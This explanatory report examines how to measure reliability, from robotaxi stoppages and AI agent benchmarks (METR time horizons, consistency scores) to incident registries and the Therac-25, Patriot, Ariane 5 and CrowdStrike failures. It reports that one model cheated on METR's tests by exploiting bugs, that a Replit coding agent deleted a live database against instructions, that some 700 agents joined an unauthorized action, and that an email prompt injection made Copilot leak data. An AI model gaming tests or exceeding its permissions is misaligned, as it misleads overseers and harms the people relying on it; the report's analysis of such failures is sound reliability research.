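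Something outside the fleet can also cause many cars to fail together. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused many of Waymo's cars to stop and block traffic. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in the same city ran out of charge and blocked roads for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The stranded cars then made the jam worse. On a normal day, a car with an almost empty battery is a minor problem because it can drive to a charger.

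Human support can also fail when many cars need it at once. Waymo's cars can ask a remote worker for information when they meet something unusual. Suppose each of 1,000 cars does this once every ten hours and each answer takes a minute. Two workers could just about keep up with the average demand. If a power cut made all the cars ask at once, even ten workers would need 100 minutes to answer them all. Records from ordinary days would accurately show that the cars rarely needed help and nearly always got it quickly, but they would not reveal the risk of such a delay.

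A shared software fault can also make cars repeat one error at different times. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall, in which a company corrects a fault with an update, because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Every car with the same software can break this rule whenever the same situation arises, whereas a human driver's misunderstanding affects only that driver. Crash counts don't include these violations when the car hits no one.

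Crash rates mostly leave out stoppages. Waymo's figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but not a blocked ambulance or a passenger stuck on a fast road. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has said combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and embarrassing traffic jams. Crash figures therefore measure only part of dependability, though the omission does not make them wrong.

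Operators could report stoppages in vehicle-hours, much as Kuhn measured telephone outages in customer-minutes. If 100 cars block the road for two hours, that is 200 vehicle-hours, the same total as 1,200 ten-minute stops. Operators would also need to state how many cars stopped at the same time, because 1,200 short stops spread over a year cause far less disruption than 100 cars stuck across one city on the same evening.

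## Tests and incident records of AI agents

The use of an AI agent that edits code or changes flight bookings cannot be measured in miles, and companies seldom publish how many tasks their agents attempt. The number of attempts in a test is known, but a typical test has only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and someone has to decide which outcomes count as failures.

### Five attempts at every task

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks. Most benchmarks give an agent one attempt at each task and report the share it completes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton gave each agent five attempts at each task. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench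 simulates airline customer service, with the agent changing bookings and issuing refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Testing agents several times on each task can reveal differences between agents with the same average score. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. The first always completes the same tasks and fails the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of completing any task. If the second agent's attempts are independent, it completes a given task at least once in five attempts 99.97% of the time, but all five times only 33% of the time. People can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they have to check all of the second agent's work.

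Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference as outcome consistency. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its attempts, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and zero if it succeeds half the time. With only five attempts, luck inflates the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 0.2 on average rather than zero, because five attempts cannot split evenly.

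Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures, which fall into four groups:

| Group | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, actions and costs across repeated attempts at the same task |
| Robustness | Accuracy under altered conditions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do |

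To test robustness, the team made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 0.2, changed the format of the data they received, and reworded each instruction five times. An agent whose task completion rate falls from 80% to 72% when its tools sometimes fail scores 0.9 (72/80) for fault robustness. To test predictability, the team asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing. To test safety, they used a language model to find broken rules in the agent's work and grade their severity.

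The overall score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because rare disasters can have little effect on an average. If an agent broke a rule in 1% of its runs, with the worst possible consequences each time, its safety score would still be 0.99.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

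Some individual measures improved. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rates better. Incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation. But agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task. Most agents coped well with failing tools, yet many did worse when the team merely reworded the instructions.

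Engineers usually define reliability as the probability of operating without failure, but Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made this score independent of accuracy, so an agent that failed every task would get full marks for outcome consistency. If an agent's success rate rises from 40% to 80%, its reliability on those tasks has doubled in the usual sense, even if its score has not changed. Most models were also already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so the overall score had less room to rise. The finding is still useful to anyone who supervises an agent, because it shows that a higher success rate does not necessarily make the remaining failures easier to anticipate. On GAIA, some of the newest models had become worse at telling their successes from their failures.

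Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. They used two benchmarks, with only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. Where they could, they set the models to vary their output as little as possible, so the results may overstate the consistency of agents run at other settings. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes, and other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. The study did not cover deliberate attacks.

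The small number of tasks also limits forecasting. By the 3/T rule, if five attempts at each of 26 tasks (130 runs) produced no severe violation, that would rule out only rates above about 2.3%, or 230 violations a day for an airline whose agent handled 10,000 requests a day. Even this bound is too optimistic, because the runs repeat the same 26 situations.

### Measuring tasks by their length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is as likely to fail as to succeed. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains this measure in detail. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six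 times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The curve gives both the 50% horizon and the 80% horizon, the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of success.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, which measures its difficulty. They do not show how long an agent can work alone, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Human time also serves as the unit of exposure, as miles do for a car.

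An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure rate thus came from differences between tasks, and a user whose work resembled the third it always failed would see it fail far more often than average.

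Most operators would want a success rate well above 50%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the 3/T rule, an agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks of the same length without a failure to show a 99% success rate at that length. METR describes its whole set as "over a hundred" tasks of all lengths.

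### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

With a formula that links success to task length, one could calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon without all those extra tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest candidate. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a human would need for the task. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, just as a radioactive sample halves in each half-life. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

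S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the Poisson model again, with human minutes as the exposure. The version of Ord's essay published by Forethought, a research organization, gives a reason to expect this model to fit. A task has many steps, and failing any one of them can end the attempt. If the steps are about equally risky, a task with twice as many steps has twice as many chances to fail.

The formula makes a prediction that anyone can check. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives

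t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h,

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A constant rate predicts 0.32 × 289 = 93 minutes for the 80% horizon, more than three times the measured value. Put another way, the formula predicts that the model should fail at about 6% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's curve has it failing at 20%.

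Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credited an analysis by Gus Hamilton with changing his mind. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard extension of the same model with one more parameter:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. When the rate falls, an agent that has completed the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. If people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore succeed more often than agents on very long tasks and less often on very short ones.

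The choice of curve matters much more at 99% than at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the formulas give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (k = 1) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Weibull, typical agent (k = 0.6) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Weibull through both measured points (k = 0.48) | 27 minutes | 2 seconds |
| METR's type of curve through both points | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

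A typical Weibull curve thus removes most, but not all, of the gap between the predicted 93 minutes and the measured 27. This puzzled Ord, because Hamilton's estimate of k for Claude Opus 4.5 was close to that of other agents, whereas its two horizons imply a lower k. METR's type of curve fitted the full data slightly better than the Weibull, and in Ord's comparison it gave a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's. He slightly prefers the Weibull but regards 99% horizons as "deeply uncertain". It is probably safest to read the table the same way, since nobody has tested enough tasks lasting a few seconds to choose between its rows.

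### Why short tasks might fail too often

The failure rate can fall without agents becoming more careful as they go, if different kinds of task have different constant rates. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 37 minutes on half of the tasks, which need a skill it mostly lacks, and of 400 hours on the other half. It would complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, matching both measured horizons. Most of its failures would come from the first half, much as a program's most active faults cause most of its early failures. This example is hypothetical, but GPT-5's results suggest something similar, since they divide into tasks it always completed and tasks it never completed.

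Broken tasks would have the same effect. If one in ten tasks of every length were impossible and the failure rate on the others were constant, the predicted 80% horizon would fall from 93 minutes to 58. Even that large a share of broken tasks would explain only about half of the gap.

Chance may also account for some of it. According to The Decoder, METR attributed an upper limit of more than 20 hours on the model's 50% horizon to limited test data. But if the rate were constant and the 80% figure accurate, the 50% horizon would be 84 minutes, and the estimate of 289 minutes would be far too high. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, plus some noise, seems a better explanation than noise alone.

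The choice of tasks also affects the horizon. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January 2026, its estimates for the same models changed. They rose by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5, and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. A new set of tasks is a new operational profile, and the failure rate changed with it, as the delivery robots' failure rate did when they moved to a rainier city.

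### When cheating counts as success

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended even more on the definition of failure. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. The same runs gave three very different horizons:

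| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

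For a forecast of dependability, counting cheating as failure is the best choice. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program wants a working program, and an agent that only finds a way to pass the tests has not provided one. The 11.3-hour figure may understate what the model could do without cheating, but that concerns its ability rather than its dependability. Excluding the runs with cheating is the least informative option, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. A driverless-car company would create a similar gap if it deleted its records of every trip on which a car broke a traffic law.

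METR adds that the amount of cheating can depend on the exact wording of the instructions. Rewording the instructions could therefore change a model's measured failure rate on the same tasks. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its report before publication, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

Reliability engineers may want an even stricter definition. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it through invalid reasoning, since the same reasoning could give a wrong answer next time. They would count it as a success if an agent noticed that it lacked the evidence for a conclusion and referred the matter to a person. A benchmark that checks only final answers would score the first case as a success and the second as a failure. The stricter definition is much harder to apply because a model's written reasoning may not show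 how it reached its answer.

### Newer tests and work inside AI companies

METR's older tasks have become too easy for the strongest models, and METR calls any time horizon above 16 hours measured with them unreliable. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen to show whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research. Five difficult tasks can reveal a good deal about a model's ability, but they are too few to estimate its failure rate with any precision. An agent that completed all five could still, at 95% confidence, fail at up to 45% of similar tasks.

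In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on work that a computer can check automatically, but the models did worse where success required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, welcomed the move towards more creative tests.

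Open-ended tasks are closer to much real work, but it is harder to define failure for them. A program either passes its checks or does not, while two experts may disagree about whether a proposed test is useful. A forecaster has to choose between precise failure rates for tasks with clear checks and rougher rates for the tasks that people more often need done.

Some AI companies have begun to publish success rates from their own work, which are closer to a field record than benchmark scores are. Naam, a commentator on technology, compares the two in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. By his reading, agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes, and agents at OpenAI do so on tasks that take about 16 minutes. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow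 for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and he says other reasonable adjustments would not change his conclusion.

Part of the difference comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures reflect specialists' times, this could account for a tenfold gap, leaving a gap of about three to four times. Real work is less tidy than a test, which could explain much of the rest. Employees may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even if the agents were getting better at any given job. A company could check for this by repeating a fixed sample of old tasks with each new model.

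Even so, the comparison is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast for the workplace. The workplace data are also limited, because each company decides what to release and counts only its own staff's tasks.

### What incident collections contain

Incident collections record failures during real use, including kinds that no test designer thought of. The AI Incident Database gathers reports, mostly from the news, of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* that it contains 878 incidents. They describe how a group of statisticians reviewed 126 of the earlier ones and classified 72 as reliability problems, of which 29 (40%) involved a death or an injury. This percentage does not show how often AI failures in general hurt people, because the news leaves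 out minor failures, such as a chatbot giving a wrong opening time.

Zheng and colleagues say that researchers can use the database to help explain why failures happen, but not to calculate the probability of an incident, because nobody knows how many systems are in use and some incidents go unreported. DR-AIR, the data repository they set up for reliability researchers, includes both incident data and other kinds of datasets. Some of the other datasets record how much the systems were used or tested, such as Californian disengagement reports with mileage and laboratory tests of image classifiers with a known number of inputs. Researchers can calculate rates from these datasets, but only for the systems and conditions each one covers.

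*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) deals specifically with agents. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and merged duplicate reports, which left 487 records from 2022 to 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to make changes, which counts as real harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because nobody documented a victim.

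| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or attempted attacks during use | 110 | 92 |
| Failures without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weaknesses disclosed to or by companies | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Real harm occurred in 38% of all records, and in 24% of the 336 records in which an agent based on generative AI took the action. Neither figure measures the risk of using an agent, because both depend on which reports are included. If researchers published another 500 harmless demonstrations, the first figure would fall from 38% to 19% without any agent becoming safer. Leaving out the ten websites that contributed the most reports would raise the second from 24% to 40%.

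Comparisons between types of agent can mislead in the same way. Among those 336 records, real harm occurred in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about assistants. Autonomy may well be dangerous, but these figures are poor evidence for it, because more than half of the records about fully autonomous agents describe failures or attacks during use, while over 90% of those about assistants describe weaknesses or demonstrations. When Kumar and colleagues used the whole registry and gave each group the same mix of sources, the shares were 45% for fully autonomous agents and 42% for assistants.

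### From incident counts to rates

If the 81 harmful events among those 336 records were a complete count, the rate would be about 8 per million tasks if agents had carried out 10 million tasks in that time, or about 8 per billion if they had carried out 10 billion. The registry is compatible with both rates, and with much higher ones if companies don't report most failures.

The unit of counting is also a problem, because the registry gives each event one record however many people it harms. According to METR's August 2026 report, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test joined an unauthorized action against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Their failures were clearly not independent, so whether the event is counted as one incident or 700 failures, its record should also include the number of agents and that they acted together.

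The registry is useful for showing which failures existing tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. The registry, by contrast, includes 92 records that involve no attacker. An agent could pass every InjecAgent case and still delete a database by its own mistake. A single documented incident is enough to justify adding a test, even though it can't be used to estimate how often the failure occurs.

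The registry has other weaknesses. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would agree. The registry also cannot show which safeguards are effective, because the sources for 390 of its 487 records lack information on whether a safeguard was in place and worked. This is partly because people rarely report accidents that a safeguard prevented.

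Pan and colleagues want future registries to publish the number of systems in use and their task-hours or tool calls. This should be easier for agents than for robots, because a provider that charges by usage already keeps a count. The provider would also have to record which model version, tools and permissions each total covers, since 10 million read-only calls provide little evidence about an agent that can delete files.

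## Accidents that followed a good record

An incident registry usually contains a few lines on each failure. After a major accident, investigators may recover wreckage, read the code and question the engineers, so they can trace the failure to a fault. Detailed accounts of this kind exist for failures of the Therac-25 radiation machine, a Patriot missile battery, the Ariane 5 rocket and a CrowdStrike software update. In all four cases, either the system itself or an earlier one with the same software had appeared to work well before the failure.

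### The Therac-25 and its borrowed software

The Therac-25 treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven machines, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. The accidents never had an official investigation, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

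The Therac-25 machines had been in use since 1983, apparently without incident. A clinic in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. The software had a longer history, because AECL had adapted it from the program for the Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20. Both earlier models had hardware interlocks, which block the beam when something is wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

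At Tyler in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine was already setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds, and the program did not check for edits during most of that time. The screen showed the correction, but the beam settings remained those for X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment because a filter on a turntable absorbs much of the beam. Another part of the program had meanwhile moved the turntable to the position for electrons, so the filter was no longer in the beam's path.

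The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The dose it showed was far too low because the beam had overloaded the dose sensors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed. The doctors had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the first overdose, the same fault gave a second patient at the clinic a fatal dose.

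The clinic's physicist had to practise typing faster before he could reproduce the overdose. Operators therefore became more likely to trigger the fault as they gained experience and typed faster, although nobody had changed the machine. They probably typed more slowly for much of the clinic's two good years.

A physicist at the University of Chicago then looked for the Therac-25's software fault in the older Therac-20. Fuses blew and breakers tripped on his machine up to three times a week when new students began using it, then not for months. He found that some of the students' unusual edits triggered the same fault, but protective circuits kept the beam off. These failures had been happening since the centre acquired the machine. Because they injured no one, only a count of blown fuses, not of injuries, would have revealed how often the software failed. The Therac-20's good safety record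 did not carry over to the Therac-25, which lacked those protective circuits, so the same fault could harm patients.

The January 1987 overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position only if a variable was not zero, and it added one to that variable on every pass through a routine. The variable could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator pressed a button just as the variable returned to zero, and the patient received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. Correcting the editing fault would not have prevented this. An AECL manager said that the wider hardware and software changes planned after Tyler would have, but the company had not yet installed them.

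AECL's 1983 safety analysis gave a probability of 10^(−11) that the computer would select the wrong energy, but it left out programming errors, partly on the grounds that extensive testing and field use had reduced them. A manager later told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of use. Even if no failures had occurred in that time, the 3/T rule would support a claim of no better than one failure in 900 hours.

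The accident record was also wrong. In February 1986, AECL told the Yakima hospital, which had reported an earlier suspicious burn, that there had apparently been no similar injuries. AECL already knew that a patient had been injured in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months before. It had blamed that accident on a switch, modified the machines and claimed they were at least five orders of magnitude safer. Yakima's physicist later cited this claim as one reason the hospital had not suspected an overdose. Leveson and Turner think the Hamilton accident was probably a software failure too.

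### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 people. *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the attack also wounded 97 and that no Patriot missiles were launched to intercept the Scud. The official account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

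The Patriot's designers intended it for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. A battery would operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5. The battery protecting Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart.

Its computer counted the time since the last restart in whole tenths of a second, then converted the count into seconds to predict where a target would appear next. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. GAO's figures match a value cut off after 23 binary digits:

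838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

Each tenth of a second was therefore about 0.0000000954 seconds too short. In 100 hours there are 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

The radar looked for the missile only inside a small predicted area, called the range gate. The clock error moved this area away from the missile:

| Hours since restart | Clock error, seconds | Shift of the range gate, metres |
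|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target fell outside the gate. The shifts in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 576 metres, still more than four times the shift at which the battery lost its target.

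Under the original conditions, the same fault did almost no harm. After four hours the clock error is about 0.014 seconds, and an aircraft at Mach 2 travels about 9 metres in that time. The error starts again from zero in each run, but a log of total operating hours would show the same 100 hours for 25 four-hour runs as for the single run at Dhahran. The hours would have had to be sorted by length of run to show why the good record did not carry over to the new conditions.

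On 11 February the Army received some evidence from the new setting, Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time and tracking fails at 50%, so the limit was 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that other users were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a length. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. A restart, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

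The data came from Israel because American commanders had decided not to attach recorders to their own Patriots. They feared, reasonably in a war, that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly, but the decision left them without measurements of how their batteries performed.

### Ariane 5 and the faster trajectory

Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives the official explanation. The rocket's inertial reference system, which measures its orientation and movement, was practically the same as Ariane 4's, particularly in its software. That system had never failed in this way on Ariane 4.

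The fault was in a function that aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could resume a countdown that stopped in its last few seconds without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it, and the board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

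Leaving working code alone is often sensible, since repairs can introduce faults. But the unchanged code received different inputs on Ariane 5, which gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the program failed to convert a value related to that velocity into a signed 16-bit integer because the value exceeded the maximum of 32,767.

The specification required the unit to shut down after any error of this kind. The standby unit ran identical software and had shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow and started to break apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

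The engineers had planned for random hardware breakdowns, and a second unit is a good defence against those. But the software switched off both units while they were in working order. This was a common-cause failure, the kind Knight and Leveson had warned about ten years earlier on the basis of their experiment.

The engineers had also considered this type of error. They found seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they had set a limit of 80% on the computer's workload, and because they believed these variables were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the variable that caused the failure, this was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the assumption. The project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory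 out of the system's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

Simulations of the whole flight might have caught the fault, but they used software models in place of the real units, partly because the engineers considered the units already fully qualified. The board saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated such critical equipment. It concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

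Suppose Ariane 4 had flown 100 times without this failure. By the 3/T rule, the chance of it on another Ariane 4 flight would be at most about 3%. Even 10,000 such flights would have given no upper limit for Ariane 5, although the component was practically unchanged, because no Ariane 4 trajectory could bring the value close to 32,767.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. It releases new versions of the software in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. In 2024 it also sent out small files of detection rules, which it classed as configuration data rather than code. It did not release these files in stages.

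CrowdStrike released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed more than 8.5 million Windows systems, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

The rules in the file used a template that CrowdStrike had introduced in February. The company stress-tested the template on 5 March, released one set of rules based on it that day and added three more in April. All four worked. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists these releases among the company's reasons for deploying the July rules, along with the March test and its trust in an automatic checking program.

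The template's definition had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Until July, every set of rules had a wildcard in the last field, meaning that any value would do, so the software never looked for the missing one. A new set of rules in July required a particular value there. The software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) has six findings:

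1. When CrowdStrike built the software, nothing checked that the number of fields in the definition matched the number of values in the code.
2. The software had no check at run time to prevent it from reading past the end of the list.
3. The automated tests of the template always used a wildcard in the 21st field.
4. The program that checked new rules before release assumed that the software would supply 21 values.
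5. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the template with one sample set of rules, but did not run each new set through the software that would read it.
6. It should have released new rules in stages.

This account comes from CrowdStrike, which had lawsuits and customers to consider. But the findings are specific and unflattering, and the company also hired two outside firms to review the code.

Every machine received the same rules, so the better unit of exposure is the set of rules rather than the machine-hour. Four sets had been released without a crash, which leaves room for a failure probability of just over 50% per release, even if the next set resembles the earlier ones. Counting machine-hours makes the same record look much stronger. If the 8.5 million machines each ran for eight hours a day from 5 March to 19 July, they ran for about 9 billion hours without a crash from these rules. The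 3/T rule would then appear to support a rate of at most one crash in 3 billion hours, which is stricter than the requirement for flight control.

CrowdStrike's good record did not carry over to the new version, and the company had not treated the change as a new version of its software. The damage was so large because CrowdStrike sent the file to so many machines at once. If it had sent the file to 1% of them first, at most about 85,000 would have crashed. Machines failed soon after loading the file, so even a short wait before sending it to the rest would probably have revealed the problem.

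### What the records had in common

The records of the Therac-20, Ariane 4 and the earlier CrowdStrike rules were accurate for the conditions in which they were collected. They did not cover the condition that later mattered: a beam without interlocks, a faster trajectory or a specific value in the 21st field. The Patriot's intended use also excluded 100-hour runs. More experience under the old conditions would not have helped, as with the delivery robots in a city with snow.

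The Therac-25's record fits this pattern less well. The machines had lacked the interlocks since 1983, so the danger was present throughout, and the record was too short to reveal it. By the 3/T rule, Tyler's record of 500 patients could rule out only an overdose rate above 6 in 1,000.

In all four cases, information about the new condition was available outside the failure record. The Chicago centre had seen fuses blow, the Army had the Israeli measurements, the Ariane engineers knew the planned trajectory, and CrowdStrike could have compared its template with its code. Comparing the old and new conditions would have been more useful than a longer record, but this is much harder to do beforehand than these accounts suggest, because only after an accident do investigators know which difference to look for. Ariane 5 differed from Ariane 4 in many ways, and according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry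 Board, reviews of a programme that size successfully handle thousands of potential failures.

### Failures without a denominator

These cases disprove the claim that software is safe in a new system because it was safe in an old one. But each report exists only because something failed, so the reports cannot show how often reuse leads to failure. The registry of AI agent incidents has the same limitation.

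A few successes appear in the reports. The Therac-20 used routines from the Therac-6, and its patients came to no harm from the shared fault. CrowdStrike's first four sets of rules worked. But these successes are on record because a related failure led someone to look into the history, and no board investigates when a company moves a program to a new product without incident.

The sample of failures is incomplete as well. Leveson and Turner note that major accidents only occasionally lead to a formal inquiry, and that fear of lawsuits and lost business keeps many details private. They cite a government study which found that the US Food and Drug Administration knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving devices in hospitals. At that rate, ten known events would mean more than 1,000 actual ones. The agency apparently did not learn of the first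 known Therac-25 overdose, in Georgia, until after the Tyler accidents, almost a year later.

Reuse looks more dangerous than it is when successes are missing from the record and safer when failures are missing, and these errors may not cancel out. Investigators are also more likely to thoroughly examine an accident that kills people or destroys a rocket than a program that quietly produces wrong results, so the published cases may overrepresent sudden failures with identifiable causes.

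The missing rate matters for the methods described earlier. Salako and colleagues suggested basing doubt about a changed system on how often similar changes had made other systems worse. That requires a list of all similar changes, including those nobody had reason to write about. Leveson and Turner describe a partial model, a US Air Force rule that contractors for space systems must report failures and accidents from earlier missions that used similar hardware. The rule covers accidents too small for a public inquiry, but calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of those missions.

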